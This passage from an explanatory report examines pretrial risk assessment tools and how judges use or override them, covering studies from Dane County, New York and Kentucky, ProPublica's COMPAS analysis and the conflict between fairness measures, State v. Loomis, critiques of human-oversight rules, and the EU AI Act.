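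Judges often departed from the advice because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The tool already had these facts, so these departures did not reflect information only the judges had. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often the judge followed the advice, but the factors the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

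Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the advice did so more often, courts could release more people without making the public less safe. This supports leniency, but it is weaker evidence that the tool can pick out the right people to release, because following the advice in this comparison means releasing more people. If detention only postpones offences, or makes later ones more likely, judges could release many more people without raising recidivism even if they chose them badly. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when judges follow advice to detain.

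### Why Dane County gave a different answer

If judges in Dane County had always followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), they would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than they did. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies tested different tools against different standards, so their results do not directly contradict this finding, although they seem to.

| | New York City | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
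|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Boosted trees trained on the city's cases | Points scale built and updated on local defendants | PSA with the county's own decision-making framework (DMF) |
| How many people the tool restricts | As many as judges did, or fewer | As many as each judge did | 36%, compared with about 25% for judges |
| What counts as failure | Mainly missed hearings | A missed hearing or a new arrest | Missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, tested separately |
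| Unknown outcomes | Estimated from similar people and from judges of differing leniency | Estimated from judges of differing leniency | Upper and lower limits |

The second row probably matters most. In the invented example below, 250 of 1,000 defendants would fail if released.

| | People restricted | Would have failed | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 75 | 175 | 175 |
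| Tool, same number of people | 250 | 95 | 155 | 155 |
| Tool, stricter table | 360 | 130 | 230 | 120 |

This tool ranks defendants better than the judge does. When both restrict the same number of defendants, it produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. With a stricter table of recommendations, it produces 55 more false positives than the judge, so a study that tests those recommendations as they stand will report that the tool restricts more people needlessly.

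The Dane County results fit this account, but we would also expect them if the PSA ranked defendants no better than the judges did, and its scores distinguished poorly between higher- and lower-risk defendants there. Judges in the two places also had different information. In Dane County they heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. In the mid-Atlantic city the prosecutor was almost never present, defenders gave only perfunctory information, and the judge had usually decided already. Judges who hear more have more chances to learn something the tool lacks, but also to be swayed by information that doesn't help predict outcomes.

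More advanced software explains little of the difference. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points scale with boosted trees like those in the New York study, the failure rate fell by only another 0.4 percentage points.

### Override limits and written reasons

If most overrides make decisions worse, a court could allow fewer of them. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would have barely changed the number of people in jail, because the tool recommended detaining 16% of defendants and judges detained 17%. In Dane County, it would have raised the use of cash bail from about 25% of cases towards 36%. Limiting overrides enforces the local table's cut-off as well as the tool's predictions, so a court should decide whether it wants that cut-off before limiting them.

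Limiting overrides would also block the good ones. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight rule suits every judge, since the best judges improve on the tool. But a court could not easily restrict only the weaker judges. Most estimates of individual judges' performance are too imprecise to identify them, and counting overrides would not help because weaker judges override the tool as often as better ones.

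The RAND results would give more support to a rule that restricted only departures towards harsher treatment. Requiring approval is not enough to keep overrides balanced. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city needed a supervisor's consent before advising a judge to depart from the tool, but they still did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

A milder measure is to require written reasons for overrides. Kentucky began requiring a brief reason in 2011, but it introduced the recommendations at the same time, so we cannot tell how much the written reasons contributed to the effects Albright measured there. Having to explain an override makes it more burdensome, which should discourage well-founded overrides as well as careless ones. Closer scrutiny also does not necessarily make judges more selective. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found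 that before elections, judges were more likely to follow advice to detain, but misconduct changed little.

Judges' reasons could be more useful as data. If judges record "no telephone number" whenever they detain someone for that reason, the court can check whether released people without telephones fail more often. An entry such as "flight risk" doesn't allow such a check, because it restates the judge's prediction without giving the fact behind it.

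### Feedback, and scores in only some cases

Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the private characteristics of released defendants who went on to fail. A list of failures alone could mislead judges. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, 100 of whom have no telephone, and 150 fail, including 15 without a telephone. A judge who reads only the files of those who failed may see a pattern. But 135 of the 900 people with a telephone also failed, so the failure rate is 15% in both groups. Judges need the failure rate with and without each characteristic. Because these rates cover only people whom judges released, the court should pool cases from many judges, including lenient ones.

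Experiments with lay people have had mixed results on whether feedback after each case improves predictions. In Green and Chen's experiment, it made risk estimates worse. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that algorithms outperformed people by an especially large margin when participants did not get immediate feedback. The tasks differed, however, because Green and Chen's participants also saw a tool's estimate. People without one may have more to learn from outcomes, such as how common reoffending is.

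Another proposal is to show judges the score only where it is likely to help. Choosing those cases by risk level is difficult because, in the mid-Atlantic results, good and bad judges overrode the tool at the same scores and for defendants with similar records. Hiding the score in some range would therefore affect both groups alike. And because those judges always had a score, we cannot tell from their decisions how well they would have decided without one. To find out, a court would have to withhold scores at random, as Dane County did.

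### Adding the facts that judges want

If judges override a tool because it leaves out things they care about, its developers could add them. *Advancing pretrial assessments*, by Hamilton, Ursino and Kigerl, describes an instrument built partly on this idea, the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS). They developed it with local data on 28,147 defendants. It combines fixed facts, such as criminal history, with "dynamic" circumstances that can change, and it includes items that judges and other officials consider important. It predicts seven outcomes and takes account of differences between men and women.

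Hamilton and colleagues, who developed PRINS, report that it was more accurate than the PSA and tools from Virginia and Ohio, especially for women, defendants of color and people at higher risk. The comparison favours PRINS because it was designed for local defendants while the other tools came from elsewhere, so some of its advantage may come from the local data rather than the additional items.

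Experiments by Lin and colleagues provide independent evidence that more facts can help an algorithm. Algorithms outperformed people when both received a fuller set of risk factors. Adding a fact to a tool also fixes the fact's weight, so a judge's mood cannot change how much it counts. If a fact does not predict anything, a model fitted to enough past cases will give it a weight close to zero.

But it may be hard to capture what the best judges know. Angelova and colleagues added details from the risk reports, including homelessness, missing telephone numbers and signs of mental illness, to their models of the judges' decisions. The model of the high-skill judges barely improved and still did slightly worse than the tool, whereas the judges beat the tool by 1.5 points. The judges' advantage must have come from details the researchers did not code, from the way the judges combined facts,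 or from the conditions they set, none of which is easy to turn into an item on a points scale.

Hamilton and colleagues also expect judges to accept a tool more readily if it includes the facts judges ask for, and therefore to use less money bail and jail. They have shown that the tool can predict, but not that judges respond this way. A judge who sees that the score already counts drug use may stop citing it as a reason to override the score, or may count it a second time. A court that adopted PRINS could test this by randomly assigning cases to the new score or the old one, then comparing how often judges override each and what happens to the people they release.

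## Race and unequal use of the same score

A court that tracks how often judges override a score can also check whether they override it equally often for Black and white defendants with the same score. If they don't, a better formula will not fix that disparity, because it comes from how judges use the score. Disparities can also come from the criminal records a tool uses or from errors in its scores. Most of the public argument has been about errors, but several experiments and court studies have examined how judges use the scores.

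### What the records contain

Risk tools do not count race, but average scores differ by race because the factors they do count are unevenly distributed across racial groups. On the scale Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, and white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to be labeled low risk. Albright found that missed hearings, felony convictions and violent convictions contributed most to the gap. Age can also contribute, because the PSA adds points for youth and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants.

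These differences may partly reflect behaviour and partly where police make arrests. Suppose 30% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence before trial. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second, so the rearrest rates are 15% and 10%. A tool trained on these arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, although they are no more likely to offend. Checking the scores against later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because the same police make those arrests.

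Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are therefore more confident in studies that predict missed hearings, which courts record regardless of how many officers patrol an area. Heavier policing can still raise a person's failure-to-appear score by adding a pending charge or a conviction. But researchers could detect this, because people from the heavily policed area would come to court more often than others with the same score.

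### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for small thefts in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanors, and COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10, or high risk. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools. He had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS scored him 3, or low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

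Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters also examined the scores of thousands of people the county had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they matched the scores to court records and checked for new offences over two years. They treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of a new offence. The table below uses their counts for Black and white defendants.

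| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |

The third and fourth rows are the basis of the charge of bias. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and three times as likely to have a high score when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of a new offence. These false positives are errors in the score and do not show whether a judge jailed the person.

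Northpointe, the company that then sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis, arguing that a score is fair if it means the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's figures largely support the company on this point, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in every risk category, which is evidence against the idea that COMPAS exaggerated their risk.

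COMPAS did much worse by this standard when ProPublica compared men and women. About 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who read the score the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar charges, criminal histories and later behaviour. This does not show that race itself raised the scores, because COMPAS uses many facts that the comparison left out.

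*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set mistakenly included too many people who reoffended. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica cited as evidence of bias. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders cannot change it.

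For bail, a bigger limitation is that ProPublica tested predictions over two years, longer than many cases last. It also did not test the separate COMPAS score for failure to appear.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool labels people in two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk are later arrested. Each label therefore means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second are labeled high risk.

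| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High label, arrested | 300 | 120 |
| High label, not arrested | 200 | 80 |
| Low label, arrested | 100 | 160 |
| Low label, not arrested | 400 | 640 |
| **Base rate (all arrested)** | **40%** | **28%** |
| **False positive rate** | **200 of 600 (33%)** | **80 of 720 (11%)** |
| **False negative rate** | **100 of 400 (25%)** | **160 of 280 (57%)** |

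Among people who are not arrested, those in the first group are three times as likely to have a high label as those in the second. This difference would occur even if the tool treated both groups the same, because more people in the first group have records that put them in the high category.

An equation shows why better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Let p be the base rate and v the share of people with a high label who are arrested. Then

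false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate).

For the first group this gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33%. If v is the same in two groups but p is not, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same unless the tool produces no false positives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise report that a tool cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once when base rates differ.

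A court could make the false positive rates equal by changing about two-thirds of the first group's high labels to low, which would bring that group's rate down to 11%. If it chose the labels at random, 36% of people with a low label in the first group would be arrested, compared with 20% in the second, and the first group's false negative rate would rise from 25% to 75%. If the tool had more than two levels, the court could change the labels of the least risky people first, which would reduce these effects but not eliminate them.

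Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. A judge who reads a label needs to know how often people with that label fail, and the label would be misleading if that rate depended on race. But a defendant who would stay out of trouble has good reason to care about the chance of getting a high label anyway. If judges jailed everyone with a high label, they would needlessly jail 200 of every 1,000 people in the first group and 80 of every 1,000 in the second, even if the tool were equally well calibrated for both.

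The false positive rate also has a weakness as a test of the tool, because it depends on whom the police arrest in the first place. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from the first group, all are labeled low risk, and 400 of them are not arrested again. The group's false positive rate falls from 33% to 20%, although the labels and outcomes of the original 1,000 people are the same.

Northpointe's standard, calibration, can also miss unfairness. A tool could give everyone in one group a 40% risk because it ignores the facts that separate the safer half from the riskier half. If that estimate matches the group's overall rate, the tool is calibrated, but a judge who jails everyone above 30% would jail the safer half as well.

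Most validation studies of pretrial tools have used a standard closer to Northpointe's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found generally similar validity across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found lower validity for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that comparing error rates might have led to a different assessment.

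### When people respond differently to the same score

Even a score that everyone accepted as fair could lead to unequal decisions. In the pawn-shop experiment described earlier, for example, a higher risk changed participants' choices for a white defendant but not for a Black one. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how race affects the use of a score. Each of their 554 lay participants read descriptions of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested, for a total of 13,850 predictions. Some participants also saw an estimate from a tool that did not use race.

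Green and Chen measured the tool's influence as in their other 2019 experiment. When the tool's estimate was lower than people's unaided estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way towards it for defendants of both races. When the tool's estimate was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. If people's unaided estimate is 30% and the tool's is 40%, these averages imply a final estimate of 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

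The tool's 25.9% stronger influence for Black defendants corresponds to a small difference in estimated risk. When the tool raised estimates, it raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. The stronger influence appeared only when the tool's estimate was about 10 points above the unaided estimate.

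Participants' departures from the tool give clearer evidence. They chose a higher risk than the tool in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of predictions about white defendants, and a lower risk in 29% and 37% respectively. Race did not predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other facts. Participants went above the tool's estimate more often for people with more prior arrests and convictions, an earlier missed hearing or a violent charge. The tool had already counted these facts, and prior arrests, convictions and missed hearings were more common among Black defendants. Hiding the defendant's race would not stop participants from counting these facts a second time.

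In a 2019 paper, Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the same recommendation differently for Black and white defendants. According to the March 2024 version of her later study, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk labels were about equally likely to get bail that required no money before the 2011 law. She estimates that the law's recommendation raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. She found no consistent gap among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation.

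If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get bail without money, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. On these figures, the scores account for about a third of the gap and judges' discretion for the rest.

Albright attributes most of the difference to the fact that judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Such a difference can arise even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 9,000 white and 500 Black defendants, and its judge increases the use of bail without money by 20 percentage points for everyone. Another has 3,000 white and 2,000 Black defendants, and its judge increases it by 5 points for everyone. Across both counties, the increase is about 16 points for white defendants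 and 8 for Black defendants.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. Her data cannot confirm this, because those places could also differ in crime, local politics or jail space. The abstract and outline of the April 2025 version of her study don't mention race, so it is unclear how the corrections that reduced her main estimate would affect the racial gap.

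### Judges and poor defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), tested whether a risk score can change how judges interpret another fact about the defendant, in this case socioeconomic status. In this sentencing experiment, mentioned earlier, 340 judges each read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions varied in whether the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and in whether the file included a risk assessment.

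*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Palo Alto University's summary of the paper, gives the estimated chances of jail or prison.

| | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Across both defendants, judges chose jail or prison about 53% of the time with or without the risk assessment, so a study that reported only the average would have found no effect. The assessment's effect differed by about 30 percentage points between the two defendants. If the judges were evenly divided among the four versions, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 10 to 50 points. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

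The researchers' explanation is that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. A risk assessment may lead judges to think more about the likelihood of another crime, and so to treat poverty as a reason for a harsher sentence. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to bail. A judge at a first appearance is not supposed to punish, so poverty is less likely to help a defendant by reducing blame. It could still make the defendant seem more likely to miss court. The researchers chose a borderline case with a moderate to high risk, where irrelevant details can affect the decision most, and they expect weaker effects in real courtrooms.

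### Compared with judges who have no score

These disparities do not by themselves show that courts would be fairer without risk tools. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), which examines more than 175,000 defendants in New York City, describes supporters' reply that a score can correct biased decisions by individual judges. On this view, the proper comparison is between judges with a score and judges without one.

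There is good evidence that judges' own decisions can treat Black and white defendants unequally. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses differences in leniency between judges in Miami and Philadelphia to study released defendants whom judges came close to detaining. If judges applied the same risk cut-off to everyone, Black and white defendants in this group should be rearrested equally often. The white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended, which suggests that judges accepted more risk from white defendants than from Black ones.

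*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses a broader test of whether judges release Black and white people at different rates when their chance of misconduct is the same. In New York City, about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remains when comparing people with the same chance of misconduct. Judges there already received recommendations from the city's pretrial agency, so the figure does not describe judges working without any tool.

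A score makes a biased judge fairer only if it replaces some of the judge's bias and the judge does not use it selectively. Simulations in which judges have no discretion suggest that the effect on racial disparities also depends on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime or jailing while also narrowing racial disparities. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that following the sentencing algorithm might have slightly increased racial disparities. The largest change would have been more frequent imprisonment of people under 23, relative to older defendants.

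Studies comparing decisions made with and without a score have mostly found that its effect differs little by race. In Green and Chen's experiment, the tool reduced the gap between participants' false positive rate and its own by about 39% for both Black and white defendants. Participants who used the tool still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. The Dane County trial found that the score had no significant effect on measures of racial fairness.

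In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on the effects of risk assessments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Lawson's team found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also few high-quality studies. This is evidence against the claim that risk tools routinely cause large increases in racial disparity. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because detecting a change in a gap takes far more cases than detecting a change in an average. If about 30% of defendants receive a given decision and half of the defendants are Black, a randomised trial needs roughly 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point change in the racial gap, and nearly 30,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point change.

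Kentucky's recommendation left Black defendants better off on average than before, but it also created a gap between them and white defendants with the same scores. Even with precise estimates that everyone accepts, people could disagree about whether the change made courts fairer, depending on whether they care more about preventing needless jailing or about equal treatment.

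## Is the judge's final say a safeguard?

In Kentucky, judges' discretion accounted for about two-thirds of the racial gap in bail decisions. Yet officials and developers usually cite that discretion as the safeguard when critics object that a risk score may be wrong or unfair, because the score is only advice and a judge decides. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed ten documents about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. All ten stressed that the people using the tools could depart from them.

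### Four premises

The argument for leaving the decision to a judge depends on four premises:

1. The judge knows things about the defendant that the tool does not.
2. The judge can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. The judge will act on that knowledge.
4. Other people can hold the judge to account for the decision.

The benefit of letting judges override a risk tool can disappear if they have no relevant information beyond the tool's, don't recognise its mistakes, don't act on the mistakes they recognise, or override too many correct predictions. Suppose a tool is wrong about 30 of 100 defendants. The judge has relevant information that the tool lacks in 15 of those cases, recognises the mistake in 10 and acts on it in 8. If the judge also overrides the tool in 10 of the 70 cases where it was right, there will be 32 errors, two more than if the judge had always followed the tool.

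How much a judge knows beyond the tool's inputs depends on the hearing. Judges in Dane County, for instance, heard much more than judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

There is weaker evidence that judges can tell when a tool is wrong. In experiments, lay participants mostly could not. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges seem to have done worse than the tool, though a minority probably did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is still little evidence about when overrides improve decisions.

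Judges often act on their disagreements by overriding recommendations. But fear of blame makes it harder for them to act on doubts about a high score than about a low one, so their discretion protects better against mistaken releases than against needless jailing.

Accountability has the same weakness, because newspapers and voters do not find out about needless detentions. A higher court can correct one only if it can see why the judge ordered it. A judge's reasons were central to the best-known American case on risk scores.

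### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

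The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report also warned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

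Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

- **Accuracy.** Loomis could not check the score because the company kept its method secret. The court replied that he had the same copy as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could correct those answers or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.
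- **An individual sentence.** COMPAS compares a person with a group, whereas a sentence should fit the person. The court agreed that this would raise a problem if the score were the determinative factor, but held that a judge could weigh it alongside other information.
- **Gender.** COMPAS took gender into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, which would have raised a separate question.

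The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court also required a written warning in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. The warning has to state these limits and give five cautions:

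- The company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
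- The developers designed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The trial judge had not seen these cautions when he sentenced Loomis, but the Supreme Court accepted his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. His statement is weak evidence that the score didn't affect the sentence, because people may not notice a score's influence on them, as Green and Chen's 2021 experiment suggested. The required warnings may not help much, since they didn't change lay people's bail decisions.

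Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it for the sentence. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She added that the court had refused to let the company that makes COMPAS file a brief, and that the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. A judge with a few minutes for each defendant is unlikely to learn more about how it works.

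*Loomis* does not settle how judges may use risk scores at bail hearings. Loomis challenged only their use at sentencing, and the court noted that due process requires different procedures for different decisions. But COMPAS reports include a pretrial score, and the state's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012 partly to predict pretrial misconduct, so a defendant could raise similar objections at a bail hearing.

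Some of the court's answers would be hard to apply to bail. The court considered risk scores a poor basis for the length of a sentence because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. A bail decision depends mainly on what the defendant will do before trial, which is what a pretrial tool predicts. This makes the score more relevant, but also more likely to determine the outcome, especially when the judge has little other information. At a first appearance, the judge also has no pre-sentence report in which the warning could appear. Some of the cautions would need rewriting for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because the points it assigns to each factor are public.

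### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Restrictions on solely automated decisions make no difference to bail in courts where a judge already decides every case.

Green first objects that these policies ask people to do something they cannot do reliably. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the original prediction. A judge can override a tool often and still do so in the wrong cases, though some European guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human reviewer approves its output without scrutiny.

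The second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm's accuracy when they adopt it and blame the person using it when something goes wrong, while the decision to adopt it gets less scrutiny. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, publicised the Wisconsin ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". Its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions.

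Green also thinks that *Loomis* contradicts itself. If judges may use a score only when they would have reached the same sentence without it, the score has no purpose, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Green may overstate the contradiction. Factors other than the score can independently support several different sentences, and the score could help a judge choose among them without being determinative. But the court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the score had made no difference, so it left unclear how much a score is allowed to influence a sentence.

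Green proposes that agencies should have to prove that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the decision requires a lot of individual discretion, people should make it without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. Researchers would test people and the algorithm together, first in laboratory experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would monitor the results after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

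Bail would probably count as a decision that requires discretion, so a court would have to show that judges decide better with a risk tool. The PSA might pass this test in some places and fail in others. It brought no detectable improvement in Dane County, but in Utah it led to fewer errors if needless restrictions and mistaken releases count equally.

One difficulty with the proposal is that laboratory experiments cannot show how judges will behave when they face real defendants and real blame. A court could address this by first using a tool only in a randomised trial, and continuing only if the trial showed a benefit. A second difficulty is that unaided judges do not have to pass any such test, so if their decisions are poor, requiring strong proof for every alternative could keep a bad system in place. Green replies that governments can reject an algorithm and still reform the system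 in other ways.

### Replies to Green

Much of Green's evidence on overrides came from experiments with lay people. The later mid-Atlantic results support his view of the average judge. But judges can protect defendants from a bad recommendation even if they predict no better than the tool. In Dane County, judges would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail if they had always followed the local decision-making framework. Judges who simply accepted more risk than the officials who wrote the framework did would have prevented some of that.

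Judges may also be able to catch rare but obvious mistakes in a record. The experiments could not test this because their records were accurate. Catching such mistakes would have little effect on a tool's average accuracy, but it could matter a great deal to the defendant.

The strongest replies do not depend on accuracy. One is that a person facing jail has a right to an individual decision. This is better understood as a right to have someone listen to the facts of one's own case and decide whether they matter. It cannot be a right to a decision free of information about groups, because judges also draw on what they have seen other defendants do. A mother might argue, for example, that a night in jail would leave her children without care. That may not affect the chance that she misses court, in which case even a perfectly accurate score would not take it into account.

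Legal scholars disagree about how far a right to a human decision should extend. Green cites Aziz Huq (2020), who doubts that people should have such a right in general, and Reuben Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgment where decisions depend on ethics and context. Bail seems to fit Binns's description, because the judge has to weigh liberty against public safety as well as predict behaviour.

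The other reply is that defendants have a right to reasons. Wisconsin's courts already treat it as a misuse of discretion when a judge imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning. Reasons allow the defendant to respond and a higher court to check the decision, whether or not the prediction turns out to be right. A points table can show how a score was reached, for example that a pending charge added three points. But it can't show why the risk justifies jail, and it contains no answer to an argument about something it doesn't count.

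A decision does not satisfy either right just because a judge made it. The judge who decided six cases in 30 minutes, using much the same script, formally made an individual decision in each. These arguments support hearings in which the judge listens and explains, but they give little support to letting a judge have the final say without listening or explaining.

### The European Union's AI Act

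The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of certain AI systems. It shows how a detailed oversight rule would apply to a similar tool in Europe, though it does not govern American bail hearings. The Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, and a fixed points scale like the PSA might not.

The provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* prohibits using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on an assessment of their personality. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly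 linked to criminal activity.

This exception fits a criminal investigation better than a bail hearing, where the question is what the defendant will do next. But the European Commission gives the example of a tool that scores the reoffending risk of young suspects in police detention, which it considers outside the ban because verifiable facts already link the suspects to a crime. The same reasoning would probably allow a pretrial tool that courts use after an arrest. On this reading, the facts behind an arrest can take a tool outside the ban even if those facts add little to the score. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the ban as limited in scope.

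A permitted tool can still be "high-risk", which brings further duties. The Commission includes in this category systems that criminal courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but systems that estimate reoffending cannot be exempt because they profile people. Software that only collects and sorts a person's earlier convictions for a case file can be exempt, although a mistake in that file could change a risk score.

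The position is less clear for a tool that predicts only missed hearings, because the Commission's example concerns new offences. The Act has a separate category for systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include software that drafts judgments or selects precedents, but no risk scores. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was a consultation document, and courts can interpret the Act differently.

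The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

These requirements go further than leaving the decision to a judge, but none of them requires evidence that judges can spot the tool's mistakes. Tests of the *Loomis* warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias may do little in practice. The article also doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which may be the larger problem where judges often override advice to release. For some biometric identification systems, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for risk scores.

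The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union has postponed them for systems in this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Certain high-risk systems used by public authorities may have until August 2030, the final deadline listed by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The original ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025.

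### Making a score contestable
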